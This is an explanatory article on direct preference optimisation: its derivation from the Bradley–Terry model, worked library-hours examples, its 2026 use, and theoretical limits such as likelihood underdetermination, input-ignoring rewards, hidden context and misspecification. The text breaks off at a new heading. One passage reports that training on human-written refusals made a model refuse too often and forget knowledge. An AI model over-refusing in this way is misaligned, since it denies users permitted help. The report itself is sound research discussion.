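# What direct preference optimisation leaves out: why a chosen answer fits its input and why a rejected one should be discouraged

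## What does direct preference optimisation train a model to do?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example holds an input, two answers to it, and a label marking the better one. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, presented the method as a way to reach, with less computation, a goal that developers had until then pursued with reinforcement learning. It soon became a common part of post-training, the phase in which developers turn a model that continues text into one that answers requests. Researchers have since asked how much a bare comparison can teach a model. The answer depends on what enters the loss, the number that training reduces.

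### A preference pair and two models

Suppose the input is a notice saying that a library closes at 8 pm from Monday to Thursday and at 6 pm on Friday, followed by a question asking when it closes on Friday. One answer is "It closes at 6 pm on Friday." The other is "It closes at 8 pm." An annotator picks the first.

The training example is then a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$, known as a preference pair. The input $x$ is everything the model receives before it answers (the notice as well as the question), $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. Real datasets hold thousands of these pairs. Rafailov and colleagues used Reddit forum posts with summaries that people had compared, and 170,000 dialogues from the AI company Anthropic, each ending in two model-written answers and a label for the one that a human preferred. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his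 textbook on learning from human feedback, that in most of the popular datasets a strong model now rates the answers of other models instead.

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the input and the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. These products are minute, so everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

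$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the log-probability of the answer. For ten tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, it is about −23, and it is lower for less likely answers.

DPO compares two models on this measure. The policy, a term from reinforcement learning, is the model being trained. It is written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy made before preference training. It has usually already gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good example answers. The two models are identical when preference training starts. The log of the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ measures how much training has since raised or lowered the log-probability of answer $y$ given input $x$.

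### From a reward to a loss

To learn from choices one needs some assumption about where choices come from. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It supposes that each answer has a score, its reward $r(x, y)$, and that the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends on the difference between their rewards:

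$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the probability.

The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses this model in two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model whose scores reproduce the annotators' choices as well as possible. They then train the policy to write answers that score well, with a penalty for straying from the reference model:

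$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers that the policy generates. It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree and grows as they diverge, and the constant $\beta$ sets its weight. The penalty keeps the policy's answers similar to those on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The second stage takes the most computation because the policy has to keep generating new answers throughout training.

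DPO rests on the fact that this maximisation has an exact solution on paper. Write the KL term out as an average and divide everything by $-\beta$, which turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

The second term can move inside the logarithm, since $r/\beta = \log e^{r/\beta}$. The bracket then compares $\pi$ with $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, the reference model's probabilities reweighted by reward. That would be a KL divergence, except that the reweighted values do not sum to one over all answers. Dividing by their sum repairs this. The sum is the normalising term, or partition function:

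$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With it in place, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) - \log Z(x)\Big], \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

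Suppose the library question has only two possible answers, and the reference model gives the correct one a probability of 0.4 and the wrong one 0.6. Their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. The reweighted values are $0.4 \times e = 1.087$ and 0.6, so $Z = 1.687$, and the best policy gives the correct answer a probability of 0.644. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is weaker, and the same rewards raise that probability above 0.999.

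None of this helps in practice so long as $Z(x)$ stands in the formula, because for a real model the sum runs over every text the model could write. The way round it is to read the formula backwards and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same input, and both of them contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$. Subtract one from the other and it cancels:

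$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\Big[\big(\log\pi^*(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big) - \big(\log\pi^*(y_l \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

In the toy case, $\log(0.644/0.4)$ is 0.477 and $\log(0.356/0.6)$ is −0.523. These values don't match the original rewards of 1 and 0, but they still differ by exactly 1.

What remains is ordinary curve fitting. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ where $\pi^*$ stood. With $Z(x)$ gone, the score of an answer is $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$, its implicit reward. Then choose the policy's parameters so that the annotators' recorded choices become as probable as possible. That gives the DPO loss:

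$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The expression inside the sigmoid, the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's, is the margin. In terms of log-probabilities it equals

$$\beta\Big[\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big) - \big(\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

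Training requires only four log-probabilities per pair of answers, with no separate reward model or freshly generated answers. Two come from the frozen reference model, so developers can compute them once in advance, which Lambert estimates halves peak memory use.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward as $\beta \log \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ loses nothing in principle. Two reward functions that differ only by some function of the input produce the same preferences and the same best policy, and every family of such functions contains exactly one member of this form, provided the reference model gives every answer some probability. But the proof is about what an unrestricted policy can represent. A real network is trained on a finite set of pairs, and a worse policy can reach the same loss on them as a better one.

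### The gradient and a worked example

Training changes the parameters in small steps against the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Write $m$ for the margin. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, and the reference model's terms drop out because that model never changes. The gradient is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

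(Anyone checking this against the 2023 paper should use the version in its main text. The derivation in the appendix has the chosen and rejected answers the wrong way round inside the sigmoid.)

The bracket contains two terms, one that raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and one that lowers that of the rejected answer. A single weight, $\beta\sigma(-m)$, multiplies both. The weight is near its maximum when the policy ranks the pair incorrectly by a wide margin, and it approaches zero as the policy comes to rank the pair correctly, so a pair that the policy has already learned contributes almost nothing further.

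Without this fading, training can ruin the model's output. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler objective that raises the log-probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones, with no such weight. On the Reddit summaries, the resulting model produced long strings of the word "when". That objective keeps rewarding a lower log-probability for rejected answers, and log-probabilities can fall without limit.

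Now put numbers to the library pair, with $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original experiments. Say the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −20 and the rejected answer −22. After some training the policy gives them −18 and −25. The log-ratios are

$$-18 - (-20) = +2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -25 - (-22) = -3$$

so the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, and the margin is $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$. The sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.622, which is the probability that the policy, read as a reward model, assigns to the annotator's actual choice. The loss is $-\log 0.622 = 0.474$. At the start of training, with policy and reference identical, the margin was 0 and the loss 0.693.

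The chosen answer is now about seven times as likely as it was, and the rejected answer about one twentieth as likely. But the loss has fallen by less than a third, because it multiplies the gap between the two log-ratios by a small $\beta$ before applying the sigmoid. The table shows how the loss and weight change as this gap widens.

| Gap between log-ratios | Margin (β = 0.1) | Loss | σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|
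| −5 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A gap of 20 means the odds between the two answers have shifted by a factor of nearly five hundred million. With a larger $\beta$, the policy reaches the same margin while staying much closer to the reference model. This is how the strength of the KL penalty still affects training, even though the loss no longer contains a KL term.

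The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. With β = 0.1, log-ratios of +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one give a loss of 0.474. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same loss, even though the chosen answer has become less likely than it was before training, which is called likelihood displacement.

### Where developers still use it

The first experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. Those leads are modest and the models are small by present standards, but DPO also saved considerable effort.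 Lambert credits it above all with lowering the barrier to experiments in post-training. Meta's Llama 3 Instruct was among the well-known models that used it.

In 2026 DPO is still a standard stage of post-training. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of detecting a model's training data, lists it as one of three key parts, with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The models reported to use it tend to be small. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes one pass of DPO after the model has learned to imitate a larger teacher, with each implicit reward averaged over the length of the answer. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model for the video platform Bilibili on more than 100,000 pairs, with $\beta = 0.1$. On the team's own test of about 300 prompts, DPO improved writing and open-ended answers, slightly improved instruction following,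 and left knowledge and reasoning almost unchanged. The models in their comparison date from 2023 and 2024, so the recipe may be older than the report.

Mistral trained the *Ministral 3* family (2026), whose models have 3 to 14 billion parameters, with an online variant of DPO. For each input, the current policy writes two answers and a reward model compares them, so the training pairs change as the policy does. Mistral reports that this aligned the models with human preferences significantly better than either supervised fine-tuning or offline DPO on a fixed dataset. OpenAI also sells DPO as a service, and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) describes experiments that used it to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini.

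Larger models built for reasoning and for work with software tools are mostly trained with methods other than DPO. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the model trains first on tasks with automatically checkable results, then on software engineering, and finally on human preferences through RLHF. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds distillation from specialised teacher models, and in the later *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) the teacher for human preferences was again trained mainly with RLHF. A practitioners' handbook, *What Broke & Why* (2026), observes that developers often skip preference tuning for this kind of work. In *Lecture 6* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert calls DPO a path to "a good/solid model, but not to the best model". He suspects that most laboratories now have the engineers to run methods with higher peak performance.

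### The missing reason

The DPO loss is computed from four log-probabilities, which depend on the input $x$ and on each token of the two answers, but it doesn't include the annotator's reasons for preferring one answer. In the library pair, the annotator may have rejected "It closes at 8 pm" because the notice gives 6 pm for Friday. A second annotator, who never looked at the notice, may have found the answer curt, and a third may have wanted it to name the day. All three produce the same triple, so the margin and the gradient are the same too. The opening words "It closes at" cancel because both answers begin with them. From the first difference onwards, the loss pushes down the probability of every token in the rejected answer, including the harmless "pm" as well as the false "8".

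To teach their model to refuse unsafe requests, Li and colleagues tried two kinds of chosen answer, refusals written by people and refusals the model itself had produced under instruction. Both were meant to teach the same lesson, but the human-written refusals were in a style the model was unlikely to produce. The pairs containing them taught the model that style along with the refusal, and training on them made it refuse too often and forget things it had known.

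Newer ways of building and labelling preference pairs still give the loss no information about why one answer was preferred. *Ministral 3* replaces the either-or label with the probability that each answer would win, which is more precise but still doesn't include the reason. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model, pairs good answers with much worse ones to get a clear contrast. According to Lambert, the chosen answers came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion, so the label in effect records which model wrote each answer.

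## What does a pairwise loss leave undetermined?

The DPO loss omits the annotator's reasons. It also does not determine how probable the policy makes each answer, or whether the policy's learned preference depends on the input.

### Probabilities that fall together

The library pair has the same loss of 0.474 whether its log-ratios are +2 and −3 or −5 and −10. In the second case, the chosen answer has fallen to about 1/150 of its original probability and the rejected one to about 1/22,000. Adding the same constant to both log-probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, which Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*.

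Later training steps don't repair the drop, because the updates shrink as the margin grows, whatever the two probabilities are by then. Both probabilities can also fall a long way, as Guo and colleagues point out, because earlier training has already made both answers far more probable than meaningless text.

The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so any probability these two answers lose goes to other text. The table gives invented figures for the library question. Policies A and B both make the chosen answer 100 times as likely as the rejected one, so their losses are equal, but B almost never gives either answer.

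| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | All other text | Loss (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.693 |
| Policy A | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.091 | 0.498 |
| Policy B | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9899 | 0.498 |

Policies like B can even be optimal. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) consider a dataset in which no answer occurs in more than one pair, and a policy with a separate parameter for every answer. The loss then approaches its minimum whenever the rejected answers' probabilities go to zero and the chosen answers keep some probability, however little. The best-scoring policies therefore include some that put nearly all their probability on text absent from the data. A larger $\beta$ slows the approach to such a policy but doesn't change the endpoint. This happens because a pair with a single label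 is fitted best by making the chosen answer certain to win, which under the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite gap in reward. Fisch and colleagues argue that real training is close to this setting, with one or a few labels per pair and billions of parameters. Their proof concerns the minima of the loss, though, and a real training run may stop far from them because it starts at the reference model and takes a limited number of steps.

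Guo and colleagues trace the fault to one part of the loss. For a single pair with margin $m$, the identity $\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m) = m$ gives

$$-\log\sigma(m) = -\frac{m}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\Big[-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m)\Big]$$

At a margin of 0.5, the equation gives $0.474 = -0.25 + 0.724$. The term $-m/2$ pushes the two answers apart with constant force. The bracketed term is smallest at $m = 0$, so it pulls the policy back towards the reference model. Guo and colleagues derive the same split for a whole distribution of answers and call the two parts the optimiser and the regulariser.

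The regulariser does not use preference labels, so it can also be computed on unlabelled pairs. Over all possible pairs of answers, it reaches its minimum only when the policy equals the reference model everywhere. DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs, where lowering both answers' probabilities by the same factor leaves it unchanged. Guo and colleagues prove that with the full version, any optimal policy gives the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ one constant value $C$ for every unlabelled answer, a higher value for answers that annotators preferred and a lower value for those they rejected. If the data contain a single pair, the chosen answer must then have become more likely, because the ratios average to one under the reference model and its ratio is the largest. The full sum over answers has too many terms to compute, so Proximalized Preference Optimization approximates it.

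In an experiment with Pythia-6.9B, a 2023 model, and the Anthropic dialogues, DPO's answers grew much longer during training while their win rate fell. With the approximated regulariser, length and win rate both held steady. But Kahneman–Tversky optimisation scores answers separately, so it should not suffer from underdetermination, and its average length still rose from 113.6 to 235.6 while its win rate fell by 6.64%. Longer answers alone are therefore weak evidence of underdetermination.

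### A reward that ignores the input

Suppose preference training teaches the policy a score $g(y)$ that depends on the answer and on nothing else. This is a response-only reward. Put into the formula for the best policy, it gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{g(y)/\beta}$$

The implicit reward is $g(y) - \beta\log Z(x)$. The $\beta\log Z(x)$ term cancels in the margin as before, so the loss on a pair becomes $-\log\sigma\big(g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big)$, which does not contain $x$. If $g$ ranks every chosen answer above its rejected partner, then multiplying $g$ by ever larger constants drives the loss towards zero.

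A function $g$ that scores answers without seeing their inputs can sometimes rank every chosen answer above the one it beat. If we remove the inputs from a dataset and draw an arrow from each chosen answer to the answer it beat, such a $g$ exists exactly when the arrows never form a loop. Long answers rarely occur twice in a dataset, so the arrows usually don't connect, and $g$ can simply be 1 for every chosen answer and 0 for every rejected one. A network has to find some pattern that produces those scores, and a spurious feature such as length may be enough.

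The resulting policy still depends on the input, but only through $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Suppose it has learned a response-only gap of 0.5 in favour of "It closes at 6 pm on Friday" over "It closes at 8 pm". With $\beta = 0.1$, this multiplies the odds of the 6 pm answer by $e^5$, about 148, for every input. Suppose the input is now a notice from another branch, which closes at 8 pm on Fridays. If the reference model favoured the 8 pm answer by 1,000 to 1, the trained policy still favours it by about 7 to 1. If the reference model favoured it by only 20 to 1, the trained policy favours the wrong answer by about 7 to 1. These errors occur where the reference model favoured the right answer by a modest margin, so they are easy to miss in a test made up of questions it answers with high confidence.

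A related problem arises even when the reward depends on the input. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, divide inputs into those for which the reference model already matches the proportions of human preferences and those for which it is far off. They prove, under mild assumptions about the labelled answers, that a policy minimising the DPO loss cannot improve on the second group without getting worse on the first. The margin is zero whenever the policy equals the reference model, and for almost any set of labels the loss can be lowered by moving the margin away from zero. Training therefore moves the policy away from the reference model even on inputs where the reference model already matched human preferences.

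Separate reward models trained with the same Bradley–Terry loss can learn the same shortcut. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) split a reward into a part that depends only on the response and a part that also depends on the prompt. They observe that ordinary training reliably widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses, but that the model may achieve this only by telling the responses apart, without using the prompt.

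A pairwise loss permits a reward that depends only on the response, but a model does not always learn one. *Poolwise (2026)* compares reward-model scores for responses paired with their own prompts, with other prompts and with a generic one. Whether a response was paired with its own prompt affected the score more than any other factor, with 4 to 18 times the effect of which response it was. This shows that a pairwise loss does not inevitably produce a response-only reward, although the result is about separate reward models and a policy's implicit reward could behave differently.

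### Two inputs that reverse the preference

One kind of data does rule out a response-only reward. Let answer $a$ beat answer $b$ for input $x_1$, and let $b$ beat $a$ for input $x_2$. The two library notices are an example if the answers are "It closes at 6 pm" and "It closes at 8 pm". Write $d = g(a) - g(b)$. The average loss over the two pairs is

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[\log(1+e^{-d}) + \log(1+e^{d})\Big] = \frac{1}{2}\log\big(2 + e^{d} + e^{-d}\big)$$

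Since $e^d + e^{-d}$ is never less than 2, the average loss is never less than $\frac{1}{2}\log 4 = \log 2$, about 0.693. It reaches that value only at $d = 0$, where $g$ scores both answers equally. This is also the loss before training starts, so training a response-only reward cannot lower the average loss. A larger gap in either direction raises it. At $d = 3$, the loss is 0.049 on one pair and 3.049 on the other, an average of 1.549. A reward that also depends on the input can put $a$ ahead by 3 for $x_1$ and $b$ ahead by 3 for $x_2$, which lowers the average to 0.049.

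The bound weakens quickly when such pairs are unbalanced or rare. If $a$ wins nine times in ten across the data, a response-only reward can reach an average loss of 0.325 by always favouring $a$. If balanced reversals make up 5% of a dataset and $g$ ranks everything else correctly, the lower bound on the average loss over the whole dataset is only 0.035, so using the input can reduce the loss very little further.

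The wording has to match as well. If the winning answer for $x_1$ is "It closes at 6 pm" and the losing answer for $x_2$ is "Closing time is 6 pm", a response-only reward can score the two sentences differently and avoid the conflict. An ordinary dataset, with new answers for each input, therefore contains few exact reversals even when its preferences depend on the inputs. Some methods construct opposed inputs to create such reversals.

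### Context that nobody recorded

Suppose the annotators had seen the two library notices, but the notices were left out of the dataset. Both pairs would then have the same input, the question about Friday alone, with opposite labels. No reward could then bring the average loss on the two pairs below $\log 2$, not even one that reads the whole input.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context: anything that affects the annotators' choices but is not an input to the learned model. It may be a fact about the situation, the annotator's identity, or the standard the annotator used. For example, in one part of the Anthropic dialogues used in the first DPO experiments, raters preferred helpful and honest answers, and in another they preferred answers that did not comply with harmful requests. Once a developer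 pools the two parts, the standard behind each label becomes hidden context.

Their main example is an imagined chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training on users' feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

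Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to such data ranks alternatives by their Borda count, the average probability that an alternative beats the others. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a score that can take any value. In the college case, suppose 80% of users value the other content at 1 and the grant information at 0, while the remaining 20% value the grant information at 10 and the other content at 0. On average, the grant information is worth 2 and the other content 0.8. But each label records only which answer was better for that user, not by how much, so the other content wins 80% of the comparisons and the learned reward ranks it first.

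DPO also fits a Bradley–Terry model, so under the same assumptions its margins average over hidden context in the same way. If the input stated the user's income, a model could learn both preferences and apply each to the right users. For cases where such context is missing, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fitting a range of possible scores to each answer. A wide range is a sign that something unrecorded matters, but it doesn't identify what.

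### Would perfect data settle it?

A defender of DPO can reply that most of these troubles come from thin data. Suppose that for every input, annotators compared every pair of answers many times, with all the relevant context recorded. If a fraction $\eta$ of them prefer $y$ to $y'$, the expected loss at margin $f$ is

$$-\eta\log\sigma(f) - (1-\eta)\log\sigma(-f)$$

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the margin $f$ is $\sigma(f) - \eta$, so the loss is smallest when $\sigma(f) = \eta$, or $f = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. If 73% of annotators prefer one answer, then $\eta = 0.73$ and the margin is about 1. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the result for any predictor that can assign a separate value to each combination of an input and two answers.

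If those preferences also follow a Bradley–Terry model, the defence holds for both of the earlier problems. The margins between all pairs of answers fix every log-ratio for that input up to a shared constant, and the constant follows because the probabilities sum to one. The policy is then fully determined for that input, and a reward that depends only on the response is ruled out wherever people's preferences change with the input.

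No dataset comes close to this coverage. The argument also requires a policy that can represent any distribution over answers, a weakness that more data cannot fix.

### Clean data and a restricted policy

Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process behind the data. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) apply the idea to DPO. Each setting of the policy's parameters implies one reward function. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of all reward functions that the policy can express in this way, and let $n_{x,y,y'}$ be the number of times the data compare $y$ with $y'$ for input $x$. With true preference probabilities $p^*$, minimising the DPO loss amounts to solving

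$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ \sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_r(y \succ y' \mid x)\Big)$$

DPO finds the true reward if it belongs to $\mathcal{R}$. Otherwise, it finds the nearest member of $\mathcal{R}$, and the counts $n$ determine which member is nearest. The choice of pairs can therefore change the result even when the annotators' preferences stay the same.

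Their example has no input, three answers and a single parameter. The true rewards of $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are 1, 2 and 0, so $y_2$ is best. The policy gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, and the reference model is the policy at $\theta = 0$, which gives each answer probability 1/3. Up to a shared constant, the implicit rewards are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0. Raising $\theta$ above 0 correctly ranks $y_1$ above $y_3$ but also ranks $y_2$ below both. If most of the data compare $y_1$ with $y_3$, the loss is lowest at a positive $\theta$.

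Solving for the minimum at $\beta = 1$, with unlimited labels in the stated proportions, gives these policies:

| Comparisons y₁–y₂ : y₂–y₃ : y₁–y₃ | θ | Probabilities of y₁, y₂, y₃ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 : 1 : 10 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |

With the lopsided data, DPO reversed the order of the two best answers and made the average answer worse than before training. This goes beyond likelihood displacement, in which the margin still grows. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so neither noise nor scarce data caused the failure. RLHF with an accurate reward model could not have lowered the average reward when starting from the same policy, because the unchanged policy already scores 1.00 with no KL penalty.

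The policy in this toy example has one parameter, while a language model has billions. But there are still vastly more combinations of inputs and answers than parameters in a language model, so Gopalan and colleagues regard misspecification as the typical case. The example proves that the failure is possible, but it doesn't show how far a large model's implicit reward ends up from the true one.

Their repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset $\delta$ to the score of each answer in the training set. The reasoning starts from policies close to the reference model, where log-probabilities change almost in proportion to the parameters. There, RLHF uses only a certain summary of the reward: each answer's reward times the gradient of its log-probability, averaged over the answers that the reference model would write. Two rewards with the same average lead to the same policy. The true reward can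 therefore be split into a part that the policy is able to express and a remainder $\delta$ whose average is zero. In the example the split is

$$(1,\,2,\,0) = (-0.5,\,0.5,\,0) + (1.5,\,1.5,\,0)$$

The gradients at the reference model are 1, −1 and 0, so the contributions of the remainder cancel. With the remainder taken care of, the expressible part gives $\theta = -0.5$ at $\beta = 1$, which favours the best answer however often each pair occurs. The AuxDPO loss carries this over to real data:

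$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(m_i + \delta_{w,i} - \delta_{l,i}\big) + \lambda\,\Big\|\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\delta_{w,i}\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i} \mid x_i) + \delta_{l,i}\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)\big)\Big\|^2$$

Training adjusts the offsets and the policy together. The penalty, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the offsets' weighted average gradient near zero. Without the penalty, the offsets alone could fit every label, and the policy would have nothing to learn.

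The theory holds for large $\beta$, which keeps the policy near the reference model. At $\beta = 1$ the approximation is rough, because the exact RLHF optimum for the three answers lies near $\theta = -1$, in the same direction as AuxDPO's target but twice as far out.

Gopalan and colleagues tested the method on models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and measured how often it scored the better answer higher on RewardBench 2. DPO improved on the untrained model's accuracy by 14.3% and AuxDPO by 32.4%. For Qwen3-0.6B, DPO lowered accuracy by 8.2% and AuxDPO raised it by 18.4%. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the Llama model answered 25.4% of questions correctly before this training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. These gains are large, but the results don't show what caused them. A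 separate offset for each training answer could also absorb wrong labels, which would help a model whether or not it was misspecified. AuxDPO also doesn't require a preference to depend on the input. If a response-only reward already fits all the pairs, it still fits them under the new loss.

### Which limits belong to the loss?

Gopalan and colleagues assume that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and study what happens when the policy is too restricted. Wills and colleagues study the opposite case, where the policy can be arbitrarily flexible but the preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry.

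Bradley–Terry gives each answer a single score, so the margins around any three answers must cancel:

$$f(y_1, y_2) + f(y_2, y_3) + f(y_3, y_1) = 0$$

Preferences that run in a circle break this rule, but preferences that rank the answers in a clear order can break it too. Suppose 73% of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, and 73% prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$. Each margin is 1, so the model requires a margin of 2 between $y_1$ and $y_3$, which means 88% agreement. If only 73% prefer $y_1$ to $y_3$, the sum around the triangle is 1 and no set of scores reproduces all three figures. Wills and colleagues call the average square of this sum the triangle-curl, $\mathcal{I}$. It is zero exactly when a Bradley–Terry model fits.

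They then give an upper bound on how far DPO's expected loss stays above the lowest value any predictor could reach. Part of the bound comes from the network's limited capacity and shrinks towards zero as the network grows. Another part, $\mathcal{I}/24$, comes from the Bradley–Terry form and stays the same at any network size. A finite dataset adds an estimation error, which a larger network may increase. If the preference probabilities and the model's scores stay within fixed bounds, the excess loss also has a lower bound proportional to $\mathcal{I}$, so the Bradley–Terry form does increase the loss, though the increase may be small. With a triangle-curl of 1, the form adds at most about 0.04 to the upper bound.

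By this account, only the triangle-curl is a fault of the score-based loss itself. The reversal in the three-answer example comes from the restricted policy, and more capacity would fix it. Likelihood underdetermination and the response-only reward come from the data. Both problems are worst when every preference is unanimous, as in a dataset with one label per pair, but the theorems exclude this case by assuming that no preference is unanimous. Wills and colleagues also judge a policy by how often it shifts the odds towards the preferred answer, and they note that both answers may lose probability when it does.

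Their guarantees cover comparisons drawn from the same distribution as the training data. If that distribution never pairs the 6 pm answer with a notice that says 8 pm, even unlimited samples from it don't determine how the policy ranks that answer for that notice.

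## Do text models trained on preferences ignore the prompt?

The DPO loss allows a model to learn preferences that don't depend on the prompt, but a trained model may not learn them. Most of the evidence comes from separate reward models, which are trained with the same Bradley–Terry loss and can also learn such preferences.

A reward model and a DPO policy may differ in how readily they learn to ignore the prompt. A reward model's score comes from a small extra layer on top of the network, which can easily learn to score long, polite answers higher whatever the prompt. A DPO policy has no scoring layer. Its implicit reward depends on how much training has changed the probability of every token in the answer, and training starts from a model that already uses the prompt to predict those tokens. Tests on reward models can therefore show whether the preference pairs and the loss allow a model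 to ignore the prompt, but DPO policies have to be tested directly to find out whether they do.

### Removing the conversation from a reward model

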